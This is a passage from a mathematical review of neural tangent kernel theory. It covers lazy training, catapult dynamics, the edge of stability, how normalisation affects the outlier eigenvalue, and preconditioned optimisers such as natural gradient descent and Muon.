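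The criterion includes the largest eigenvalue, because ‖J‖² = λmax(Θ). The ratio therefore describes an error along the outlier's eigenvector, which takes the smallest parameter change to remove. To remove an error along another eigenvector, the parameters must move a distance of ‖y − f‖/√λᵢ. In the ReLU network with 1,000 examples, where the eigenvalues are 640 and 3.36, an error that sums to zero across the examples needs a step about 14 times as long as an error of the same size along the outlier's eigenvector.

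A guarantee for the whole of training must cover those longer distances. For squared loss and zero initial output, the theorem of Chizat and colleagues requires α to exceed a multiple of ‖y‖ √λmax / λmin^(3/2) times the largest rate at which J can change. Other things being equal, an outlier 190 times as large as the smallest eigenvalue raises the required α by a factor of √190, again about 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may be lazy at smaller α.

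### Scale and width

Width makes a network lazy only in combination with a choice of scale. For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues write the output as a factor times a sum over M hidden units, whose contributions average to zero at initialisation. They show that the expected ratio is then at most of order

1/√M + 1/(M × factor)

With the factor 1/√M of the NTK parameterisation, both terms vanish as the network widens. With a factor of 1/M, the second term stays at order 1, and the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. In the infinite-width limit with this scaling, known as the mean-field limit, networks follow a different, non-linear equation. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also stresses that infinite width does not imply laziness and that non-lazy limits can perform better.

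Larger initial weights, like a larger multiplier, make training lazier. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on a target function made from three ReLU units, with 100-dimensional inputs. As they increased the initial weights, test error rose until it reached that of the linearised model. Convolutional networks for image recognition also got worse as training became lazier, eventually doing no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of such networks.

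### The theorem for wide networks

The infinite-width result of Jacot and colleagues covers gradient flow over a finite time. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended it to gradient descent with finite steps and to unlimited training time in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They assume squared loss, hidden layers of equal width M and a positive smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. With the loss averaged over examples, the learning rate must satisfy

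η < 2N / (λmin(Θ) + λmax(Θ))

Then, with high probability, throughout training the network's output stays within order 1/√M of its linearisation's output, Θ changes by at most order 1/√M, and the parameters move a distance of at most order 1.

This limit is the best fixed rate from the previous section, only 0.5% below the critical rate in the 1,000-example ReLU network. The theorem therefore covers almost the whole range of rates at which the linearised model converges, and the outlier almost entirely determines where that range ends.

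The measured drift was smaller than the proved bound. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and the relative change in Θ fell roughly like 1/M. Huang and Yau have since proved this rate at fixed depth, as Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) note in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*. The gap between the initial kernel and its infinite-width limit shrinks more slowly, like 1/√M. For a finite network, the kernel computed from its actual starting weights is therefore more accurate than the limit, and Lee and colleagues found that it predicted training better.

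The linear approximation also worked for larger networks. A wide residual network with 1,024 channels and its linearisation followed similar paths when trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with squared loss, mini-batches and momentum. The approximation error fell with width but grew with dataset size. For most of these comparisons, Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for gradient descent to follow gradient flow closely, so the tests provide little evidence about rates near the limit.

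### Why the Jacobian hardly changes

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) disputes the common explanation that the kernel stays constant because the weights of a wide network barely move. Each weight in a network with one hidden layer moves by only about 1/√M, but there are of order M weights, so the parameter vector moves a distance of order 1. It cannot move less, because the gradient of the output has bounded length. In the ReLU example, where a single gradient has squared length 4, changing one output by 1 takes a step of at least about ½, however wide the network is.

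Their own explanation relies on the Hessian of the network's output, as opposed to the Hessian of the loss. Suppose a network has a single input x and fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1, and that only its hidden weights wᵢ change:

f = (1/√M) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢx)

Each hidden weight appears in only one term of the sum, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries vᵢφ″(wᵢx)x²/√M. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order 1/√M if φ″ is bounded. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of M terms of order 1/M, so it is of order 1. When the weights move a distance of order 1, the gradient can therefore change by only about 1/√M. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks with a linear output layer, where the same bound holds up to logarithmic factors.

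They also deny that rescaling explains the constant kernel. A large multiplier makes the lazy ratio small by making the targets small relative to the outputs the model can produce. In the usual wide network, the initial error is of order 1, and ‖∇²f‖/‖J‖² becomes small instead.

The two accounts are closer than this suggests. With a factor of 1/M in front of the sum, ‖∇²f‖ and ‖J‖² are both of order 1/M, so their ratio is of order 1. Multiplying the output by √M gives the NTK parameterisation and lowers the ratio to order 1/√M. The width still matters, because a multiplier of √M would normally make the initial output very large. In a wide network, the hidden units' contributions have random signs and cancel enough to keep the initial output at order 1.

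By the same Hessian argument, some wide networks have a kernel that is not constant. If we apply a non-linear function ψ to the output, the Hessian gains the term ψ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ, whose norm is of order 1 at any width. The kernel becomes ψ′(f)²Θ, which changes whenever the output does, even though each weight still moves very little. A narrow layer in a wide network has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent can still fit the data in some of these networks, because convergence requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay away from zero.

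### Depth relative to width

In all these width limits, the depth L is fixed. Seleznova and Kutyniok tested what happens when L is comparable to M, using tanh and ReLU networks of widths 50 to 500. For each setting, they drew 200 random networks and compared the mean square of a diagonal kernel entry with the square of its mean. A ratio near 1 means that the kernel is almost the same for every draw, as the theory assumes.

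In the ordered phase, where gradients shrink as they propagate backward, the ratio stayed near 1 at any depth, and training changed the kernel only slightly. In the chaotic phase, where gradients grow, the ratio increased exponentially with L/M, and training changed the kernel substantially, especially in deeper networks. On the boundary between the phases, the kernel's random variation was a noticeable fraction of its mean. Hanin and Nica had already proved the exponential dependence on L/M for ReLU networks with weight variance 2/width and no biases.

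The theory is therefore least reliable for deep networks in the chaotic phase, where it predicts the fastest training.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (November 2025) questions two standard conclusions about infinitely wide networks, one of which is that their hidden activations do not change during training. In experiments with wide ReLU networks, the change in each hidden unit shrank toward zero as the width grew, but the norm of the vector of all these changes did not. The paper also proves that the activations of the last hidden layer do not stay constant.

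Changes in the hidden activations are compatible with a constant kernel. If each of M activations changes by order 1/√M, the changes form a vector of length order 1, which is enough to change the output. But the full activation vector has length of order √M, and the kernel depends on inner products divided by M, which change by at most about 1/√M. The hidden layers therefore do change during training, but this does not show that the kernel adapts to the data.

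*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* finds that an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps a non-trivial output as it gets deeper if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. The width must grow much faster than the depth, so the depth-to-width ratio L/M tends to zero and the random variation that Seleznova and Kutyniok measured does not arise. Very deep networks give the same prediction for every new input when the depth goes to infinity with a fixed dataset or when training continues until convergence.

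### Above the critical rate

Suppose that a network is wide and shallow enough to be lazy, but the learning rate exceeds 2/λmax(F). The linearised model then diverges. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that the network itself may not. They solved a linear network with one hidden layer, starting with the case of a single example x = 1 with target 0. With hidden weights u and output weights v, each a list of M numbers, the output and the loss are

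f = vᵀu/√M,  E = f²/2

The kernel is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/M, which is about 2 at initialisation. A gradient step replaces u with u − ηfv/√M and v with v − ηfu/√M. Multiplying out gives two exact equations:

f(t + 1) = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/M) f(t)

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + (ηf²/M)(ηλ − 4)

with f and λ on the right taken at step t. In the second equation, λ is the squared length of the weight vector divided by M. Because the target is zero, the gradient pulls the weights towards zero, which lowers λ by 4ηf²/M. But the step also has a length of its own, which adds η²f²λ/M. The pull wins as long as ηλ is below 4.

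While f is of order 1, the terms containing f²/M are negligible in a wide network, so the kernel is constant. In this regime f converges if η is below the critical rate 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f at first grows exponentially and changes sign at every step. Once f² is comparable to M, λ decreases substantially, as the second equation shows. When λ has fallen below 2/η, f shrinks and the loss goes to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

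For example, take M = 1,000, f = 1 and λ = 2 at the start. The critical rate is 1, and at η = 1.2 the equations give:

| Step | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 36 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 1.22 |

At η = 1.2, the final λ is well below 2/η = 1.67. At η = 1.5, the same starting point gives a final λ of about 0.12. Above η = 4/λ₀ = 2, both f and λ grow at every step and training diverges.

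The number of steps before λ falls is proportional to log M, because f has to grow from order 1 to order √M. The catapult is therefore consistent with the infinite-width theory, which takes the width to infinity at a fixed number of steps. In that limit λ doesn't have time to fall, and the loss diverges. The catapult still occurs at any width if the number of steps grows like log M.

With many examples and general targets, the error grows fastest along the top eigenvector of Θ and soon points almost entirely in that direction. The largest eigenvalue and the error's component along this eigenvector then obey nearly the same two equations. In a non-centred network, this eigenvector corresponds to the outlier eigenvalue, so the outputs on all examples should rise and fall together.

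### The catapult in practical networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with squared loss. Below the critical rate, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Above it, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue settled below 2/η. The main discrepancy was that the upper limit for ReLU networks was about 12/λ₀ instead of the predicted 4/λ₀. They suspect that ReLU provides another way to reduce curvature, but have not derived the factor of 12.

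By this rule, the 1,000-example ReLU network could train at learning rates up to about 19, which is six times its critical rate but far below the rate of 595 that removing the outlier would allow. The catapult therefore removes only a small part of the restriction, and the maximum rate is still inversely proportional to the outlier.

After the catapult, the network can become lazy again. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a ReLU network after ten steps, when the loss had come back down. The linear model matched the full network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, whereas a linearisation at step 0 fails at these rates.

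The networks also reached their best test accuracy above the critical rate when every run had the same number of steps. This comparison favours high rates because each step is larger. When the runs were matched on η times the number of steps and then trained further at a common low rate, a residual network still did best above the critical rate. A convolutional network did about equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to its final curvature.

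### The edge of stability

A learning rate below the critical value at initialisation does not guarantee lazy training either. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian H, during full-batch gradient descent. They report that it usually rises while it is below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. When it reaches 2/η, the parameters begin to oscillate along the top eigenvector and the loss spikes, but training does not diverge. The sharpness stays at or just above 2/η, and the loss keeps falling over long periods despite short-term fluctuations.

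For one convolutional VGG network on CIFAR-10, sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The critical learning rate therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.0009, so a calculation based on the initial outlier would overestimate the critical rate at the peak by a factor of about 350.

Two further experiments support the view that the learning rate limits the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 midway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. When they trained with momentum μ, the sharpness levelled off at 2(1 + μ)/η, the threshold from the previous section.

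In an infinitely wide network in the NTK parameterisation, the sharpness hardly changes, so a network that starts below 2/η stays there. Cohen and colleagues found accordingly that wider networks sharpened less. Progressive sharpening is thus evidence that a network has left the lazy regime, at least under squared loss. (Under cross-entropy, the Hessian can change even with a constant kernel.)

### Why the sharpness stops at 2/η

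The explanation with the most support involves the third derivatives of the loss. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point θ̄ along the top eigenvector u of the Hessian, with displacement x. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

∇E(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇E(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The displacement changes sign at each step, so the middle term averages to nearly zero, but the last term does not because x² is always positive. Gradient descent therefore reduces the sharpness as well as the loss, and it reduces the sharpness more strongly as the oscillation grows. When S drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and sharpening can resume.

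Damian and co-authors developed this argument, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) used it in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* to derive an equation for the path of training with the oscillations averaged out. The derivation is informal, but its numerical predictions matched long training runs on a variety of practical networks. Cohen and colleagues note that with one unstable eigenvalue the process resembles a series of catapults, while several unstable eigenvalues interact in more complicated ways.

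The original argument also assumes that the parameters can approach a minimum while staying within a stable set. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail in networks with a single scalar input, and proves that such a set exists for a two-layer linear network with two-dimensional inputs.

Litman (2026) aims to explain in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* why training reaches 2/η from any starting point. Let d be one step of gradient descent and r a weighted average of the curvature along it. Since the gradient is −d/η, the step changes the loss by exactly −‖d‖²(2/η − r)/2. Summing over all steps and rearranging gives

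average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in the loss) / (sum of ‖d‖²)

where the average weights each step by ‖d‖². The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the sum of ‖d‖² grows without limit, the average curvature must approach 2/η.

The formula is exact, but it guarantees an average curvature near 2/η only when the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound. On a quadratic loss with constant curvature S below 2/η, the steps shrink geometrically, so this sum is finite and the formula returns S. The same applies to a lazy network. The theorem explains why an optimiser that keeps taking substantial steps without diverging must have an average curvature near 2/η, but not why the curvature rises to that level.

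*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves that gradient descent can converge to a continuous set of minima when the learning rate equals 2/λmax at one of them and training starts nearby. The two main conditions are that the sharpness changes along the set at that minimum and that a combination of third and fourth derivatives is positive. For a loss E with one parameter, the second condition is 3(E‴)² > E″E⁗. The proof separates motion across the set, where the parameters can settle into jumping back and forth between two points, from motion along it, where they drift towards lower sharpness.

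Gan also assumes that the largest eigenvalue is unique. A network with several outputs violates this assumption in the infinite-width limit because it has one outlier per output and these outliers are all equal. At finite width, they differ slightly. Experiments suggest that the condition on the derivatives holds in practical networks, but no theory yet explains why.

### What drives the sharpening

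*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports proofs of progressive sharpening for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic non-linear ones. In October 2026, *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* added a proof for a very small ReLU network with logistic loss. For suitable starting weights and learning rates η of at least 0.9, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The same hidden units stay active throughout, and the sharpness rises because the outputs move towards zero, where the logistic loss curves most strongly. This mechanism therefore cannot explain sharpening under squared loss.

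*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilise for that model, and if the learning rate is small enough to let it rise. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches, but omits width because published observations disagree. The error of the linear approximation also grew with dataset size in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and with depth outside the ordered phase in Seleznova and Kutyniok's. A constant kernel is therefore a poor assumption for a deep network trained on a large dataset, unless the network is extremely wide.

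## Can normalisation or preconditioning remove the outliers?

The outliers come from a gradient component that all training examples share. Normalisation can remove this component by changing the network's outputs, but only if it averages over the right quantity in the right place. Preconditioning leaves the network unchanged and rescales each training step by a different factor in each direction. In the ideal lazy case, it equalises all the convergence rates, but it takes a lot of computation and can lead to worse predictions on new data.

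### Subtracting the mean output

In parameter space, the outlier of output k points along the average gradient ḡₖ. Suppose we subtract from each output its average over the training examples:

f̄ₖ(xₙ) = fₖ(xₙ) − (1/N) Σₘ fₖ(xₘ)

Each example's gradient then loses the part ḡₖ, so the new gradients average to zero, and the Fisher matrix becomes

F̄ = F − Σₖ ḡₖḡₖᵀ

For uncorrelated inputs at infinite width, this sets the eigenvalue of the constant vector to zero and leaves the others at a − b. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, the NTK eigenvalue of 640 drops to zero and the other 999 stay at 3.36.

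The subtraction also stops the network from learning the average target, so the output needs a new trainable bias. In the standard parameterisation, this bias gives F an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at any width.

Karakida and colleagues proved what happens to the largest eigenvalue of F in two cases. If N stays fixed, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the width M. If N grows in proportion to M, it falls from order M to at most order √M, and in their experiments it was of order 1. The infinite-width formulas for the ReLU network illustrate both cases, leaving out the new bias:

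| M | N | Largest eigenvalue of F | After mean subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 335 | 16.8 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 670 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 1.68 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 638 | 1.68 |

With N fixed, a learning rate proportional to 1/M compensates for the growth that remains.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean over examples and divides by the standard deviation. Karakida and colleagues found that the division changes only constant factors. Mean subtraction also removes the outliers under cross-entropy, because the eigenvalues of F_cross cannot exceed those of F̄.

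To test the effect on training, they trained three-layer ReLU networks of various widths on 1,000 Gaussian inputs for 1,000 steps, with targets from a random network of the same architecture. Without normalisation, wide networks again diverged above the predicted critical learning rate. With the mean subtracted, they converged at much larger rates, and the upper limit on the rate did not depend on the width. For their weight and bias variances, the formulas at M = 1,000 give a critical rate of about 0.0004 without the subtraction and at most 0.2 with it.

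Because N was fixed, the critical learning rate cannot stay independent of width in arbitrarily wide networks, and it should fall as 1/M again once M is much larger than 1,000. Each result came from a single run, and the final loss varied with the random seed, especially in the normalised networks. The theory takes the mean over the whole training set, but in practice batch normalisation uses small batches.

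### Why the position of batch normalisation matters

Results on other forms of normalisation seem to conflict. Karakida and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation in the hidden layers and layer normalisation both leave an outlier of order M. In *Order and Chaos*, Jacot and colleagues find that both methods can suppress the kernel's constant component. But they apply the methods at different points in the network:

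| Operation | Averages over | Effect on the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation before φ in the hidden layers | Examples | Remains, for non-negative φ |
| Batch normalisation after the last φ | Examples | Removed, except for the output bias |
| Layer normalisation before φ | Units in a layer | Remains |
| Layer normalisation after φ | Units in a layer | Removed if there are no biases |
| Layer normalisation of the outputs | Outputs of one example | Remains |

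Karakida and colleagues normalise each hidden unit's value before the activation function φ, but they do not normalise the output layer. ReLU then makes the centred values non-negative, so the last hidden layer again has a positive mean. This produces an outlier even if only the output weights are trained, as in linear regression. For ReLU and many examples, their lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of F is about M/(2π), where M is the width. At a width of 1,000, the bound is about 159.

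Jacot and colleagues put batch normalisation after the last activation function. The output is linear in the last hidden activations, so centring these activations over the examples is equivalent to subtracting the mean output. Their result therefore agrees with Karakida and colleagues' result on mean subtraction.

Jacot and colleagues measure the constant component by 1ᵀΘ1/N, where 1 is the vector of ones, and state that normalisation reduces it to β², where β is the strength of the biases. This leaves out a factor of N. After normalisation, the outputs sum to Nβ times the output bias. The squared derivative of this sum with respect to the output bias is N²β², and dividing by N gives Nβ². With β = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the constant component is 10. This is far below 640, but it grows with the number of examples unless the output bias has its own smaller learning rate.

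### Layer normalisation

For each example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean over a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. In a wide random network, the values before φ already average to almost zero across the units. If all inputs have the same length, these values also have the same variance on every example. Layer normalisation before φ therefore has no effect in the infinite-width limit, as Jacot and colleagues prove.

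Normalisation affects the kernel when the inputs differ in length. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that layer normalisation after a first linear layer makes all diagonal entries of the infinite-width kernel equal. But this does not remove the overlap between different examples, which causes the outlier.

Karakida and colleagues also normalise the output layer, taking the mean over the C outputs for each example. The outlier comes from a shift in one output across all examples. With ten outputs, subtracting the mean removes only a tenth of the squared length of this shift. They prove that the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to M if there are more than two outputs. With two, normalisation always turns the outputs into +1 and −1, so F is zero and the network cannot learn.

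*Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) analyses networks that map positions, such as pixel coordinates, to values. It finds that layer normalisation lowers an upper bound on the largest NTK eigenvalue. This result does not contradict Karakida and colleagues, because the eigenvalue could still grow with the width.

### Activation functions with zero mean

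Layer normalisation after φ has a different effect, because the activations can have a non-zero mean across units. In a wide layer this mean is almost the same for every example. Jacot and colleagues prove that subtracting it and rescaling is equivalent to replacing φ with

φ̄(u) = (φ(u) − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of φ(g) for a standard Gaussian g. For ReLU, m ≈ 0.40 and s ≈ 0.58. We can also use φ̄ directly and omit the normalisation layer. Without biases, the network is then centred, so uncorrelated inputs produce no outlier.

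Biases bring it back, and its size then depends on the depth. Jacot and colleagues prove that the average of φ̄′(g)² is above 1 for any non-linear φ̄, and for the shifted ReLU it is 1.47. With weak biases, the network is therefore in the chaotic phase. For 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, β = 0.1 and weights scaled to keep the variance constant, the recursions give these ratios of the outlier to the other eigenvalues:

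| Layers L | Ordinary ReLU | ReLU shifted to zero mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 203 | 11 |
| 6 | 452 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 506 | 1.7 |

Whether an outlier remains therefore also depends on the order of limits. Karakida and colleagues fix the depth and let the width grow, and in that limit even weak biases leave an outlier. Jacot and colleagues let the width grow first and then the depth, and the constant component becomes negligible relative to the diagonal. But too much depth in this phase prevents the network from generalising.

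Jacot and colleagues tried these ideas on generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training can fail when the generator produces nearly the same image for every input, which they attribute to the kernel's constant component. With a zero-mean activation function, a new parameterisation and separate learning rates for each layer, they obtained good images of faces without batch normalisation. Because they made these changes together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the zero-mean activation function.

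### Dividing out the eigenvalues

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix G:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) − η G⁻¹∇E

The outputs then follow the usual equation with J G⁻¹ Jᵀ in place of Θ. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) uses this kernel to compare optimisers, following the survey by Kopaničáková and Riccietti (2026), *Introduction to optimization methods for training SciML models*. Gradient descent uses G = I, while Adam uses a diagonal G estimated from recent squared gradients. Choosing a G other than the identity is an attempt to bring the kernel's eigenvalues closer together.

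Natural gradient descent uses G = F. In a network with more parameters than training outputs, F has no inverse, so we use the pseudo-inverse F⁺, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. If Θ is invertible, J F⁺ Jᵀ = N I, and the error obeys

e(t + 1) = (1 − η) e(t)

All components of the error now shrink at the same rate. In the linearised ReLU network with 1,000 examples, one step with η = 1 removes the whole error, while gradient descent at half the critical rate needs about 870 steps to reduce every component to 1% of its initial size.

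Karakida and Osawa (2020) proved in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* that sufficiently wide deep networks follow this equation. They also showed that natural gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent converge to the same function in this limit, including on new inputs.

In practice, users of natural gradient descent usually add damping, which replaces F with F + ρI for some small ρ > 0. A component whose eigenvalue in F is μ then converges at the rate ημ/(μ + ρ). Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, point out that setting ρ to the smallest eigenvalue reduces the condition number to about 2. In the ReLU example, where F has eigenvalues 0.640 and 0.00336, damping has this effect at η = 1:

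| Damping ρ | Share of the outlier component removed per step | Share of the others | Steps to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00336 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.033 | 140 |

### Cheaper approximations to the Fisher matrix

F has P² entries, so a network with 150,000 parameters already needs more than 22 billion. Karakida and Osawa studied which cheaper matrices still make all components of the training error converge at one rate, in the infinite-width limit and with damping close to zero:

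| Approximation | What it keeps | One rate for all components? |
|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal | Entries within each layer | Yes |
| Block tri-diagonal | Entries within a layer and between neighbouring layers | Only at some depths |
| K-FAC | A product of two small matrices per layer | Yes, for one output and linearly independent inputs |
| Unit-wise | Entries for the weights into the same unit | Yes, under similar conditions |
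| Entry-wise | Only the diagonal | No |

With block-diagonal preconditioning, each layer's update corrects the entire error on its own, so L layers together overcorrect by a factor of L. Dividing the learning rate by L fixes this. On 100 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, a block-diagonal method with a learning rate below its optimum converged faster than gradient descent at half its critical rate.

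Karakida and colleagues showed that each layer's diagonal block has outliers of order M, as F does. These outliers do not slow natural gradient descent, because multiplying by the inverse cancels them. The blocks are hard to invert because of their eigenvalues near zero.

Adding the interactions between neighbouring layers can make the method worse. The tri-diagonal approximation corresponds to an L-by-L matrix with ones on and next to the diagonal, which has no inverse at L = 5, 8, 11 and so on. In experiments, training diverged as the damping approached zero with five layers, but not with four. With three layers the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, 1 − √2, which contradicts Karakida and Osawa's description of it as positive definite at every depth where it has an inverse. Their formula for zero damping still holds because it needs only an inverse, but the negative eigenvalue makes the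 damped matrix singular for some positive values of ρ.

K-FAC works because each layer's contribution to the kernel is the entry-by-entry product of two matrices, one of forward overlaps and one of backward overlaps. K-FAC inverts the two matrices separately, which turns each into the identity, so their entry-by-entry product is also the identity. If there are more examples than input dimensions, the inputs first need a special transformation. Karakida and Osawa left the case of several outputs open.

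With the entry-wise approximation, the condition number was lower than that of the NTK but stayed above 1 even in wide networks. The outlier's direction combines very many weights, so rescaling each weight separately cannot isolate it. Adam's preconditioner is also diagonal, although Karakida and Osawa did not analyse Adam.

The approximations give the same training curve but different predictions on new inputs. The block-diagonal method, for example, converges to the average of the L functions obtained by training each layer alone. Test accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10, calculated from the infinite-width formulas, were comparable but not identical across the approximations.

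### Small eigenvalues and generalisation

Natural gradient descent must move the parameters far to correct errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. In the ReLU example, removing an error of length 1 takes a parameter step of length 0.55 for most components, but about 9 for the difference between the outputs at two inputs one degree apart. Small mistakes in the labels or the numerical inverse then cause large changes in the parameters, and a network of finite width may no longer behave like its linearisation.

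Damping shortens these steps but slows the components with small eigenvalues. Jiang and colleagues also consider a pseudo-inverse that treats every eigenvalue below a threshold as zero, so that components above the threshold all converge at the same rate and the rest never converge. When they fitted a sum of three sine waves with a small network, the first ten frequencies converged at almost the same rate, but this advantage ended when the network left the lazy regime.

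Jiang and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it starts to do well on new data. On MNIST with enlarged initial weights, damped preconditioning shortened the delay but gave lower final test accuracy than first-order methods such as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, a preconditioned method reached 45% validation accuracy, while Adam reached 100%. They cite earlier reports of poor generalisation by Wadia and co-authors (2021) and Buffelli and co-authors (2024).

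Faster convergence alone cannot explain these results, because natural gradient descent and gradient descent converge to the same function in the infinite-width limit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that preconditioned methods fit the data while staying close to the lazy regime, and so learn fewer useful features. In support, they trained on MNIST with 2,000 preconditioned steps and then 20,000 steps of AdamW, and the test accuracy matched or exceeded that of first-order training. Another possible cause is that gradient descent stopped early has not yet fitted the components with small eigenvalues, where label noise does the most damage.

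### Muon and the mean of the activations

Since 2025, much of the interest in preconditioning has centred on Muon, an optimiser for large language models. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but nearly equal singular values. It does not compute F, but the mean of the activations may explain part of its advantage.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, compare one such step, without momentum, with one step of gradient descent. The guaranteed fall in the loss is larger for the equalised step if the nuclear rank of the gradient exceeds the stable rank of the layer's incoming activations. The nuclear rank is the square of the sum of the gradient's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. The stable rank is the sum of the activations' squared singular values, divided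 by the largest of those squares.

A non-zero mean makes one singular value of the activations dominate, which keeps their stable rank low. For ReLU units and uncorrelated inputs, the stable rank tends to π as the width and the number of examples grow. This mean also causes the outlier eigenvalue that limits gradient descent.

In a regression on random ReLU features, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the equalised steps converged much faster than gradient descent. Gradient descent was faster when they replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of units together and gives features with a mean close to zero.

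The evidence from language models is less direct. Wang and colleagues tested Muon on a transformer with 160 million parameters. With ordinary activations, switching only the output matrices of the fully connected blocks from Adam to Muon gave 62% of the improvement from using Muon on all the attention and fully connected weights. With gated activations such as SwiGLU, it gave 27%. This fits the explanation based on the mean, but the total improvement in validation loss was about the same in both models, 0.36 and 0.37. The mean may therefore determine which layers benefit most from Muon, but it does not account for the whole benefit.

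Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, use the NTK to prove that Muon can reach any positive training loss ε in a wide network with one hidden ReLU layer. The guaranteed number of steps grows like 1/√ε, compared with log(1/ε) for gradient descent. Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so a fixed learning rate has to be small enough to reach the target loss. The result does not show that Muon is faster than gradient descent. The same proof also covers a method that only rescales the whole gradient to length 1. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs, the theorem requires more than 10³¹ hidden units, although all 30 of the paper's test runs reached the target loss at far smaller widths.

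*PC Layer* (2026) instead preconditions the weight matrices of language models during pre-training. Its NTK analysis proves that limiting the norms of the weight matrices limits the largest eigenvalue in deep linear networks. In a linear network without biases, the mean of the activations does not produce an outlier, so this result does not show that the method would remove such an outlier in a ReLU network.

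## Which outliers appear when a network learns features?

The outlier that comes from the mean of the activations is present before training. Its eigenvector is nearly constant, so it carries almost no information about the labels beyond their average. When training changes the kernel substantially, further outliers can form whose eigenvectors align with the labels. These task outliers appear even in networks with zero-mean activations that start with no outlier.

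### How training creates an outlier

A linear network with one hidden layer and no biases is enough to produce a task outlier. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, solved this case for small initial weights. The output is f(x) = vᵀWx, with M₀ inputs and M hidden units. Its gradient with respect to v is Wx, and its gradient with respect to W is vxᵀ, so

Θ = X(WᵀW + ‖v‖² I)Xᵀ

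where X has one input per row. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and are whitened, meaning that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between components. Then XᵀX = N I, and the non-zero eigenvalues of Θ/N are those of WᵀW + ‖v‖² I.

Let the target be s zᵀx, where z is a vector of length 1 and s > 0 is the strength of the signal. Under gradient flow with η = 1,

dv/dt = W(sz − Wᵀv),  dW/dt = v(sz − Wᵀv)ᵀ

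While the weights are very small, Wᵀv is negligible and W changes only along z. With w = Wz, the equations become dv/dt = sw and dw/dt = sv, so v + w grows like exp(st) and v − w shrinks. As w grows, it adds a rank-one term along z to WᵀW, while the increase in ‖v‖² raises all the eigenvalues equally.

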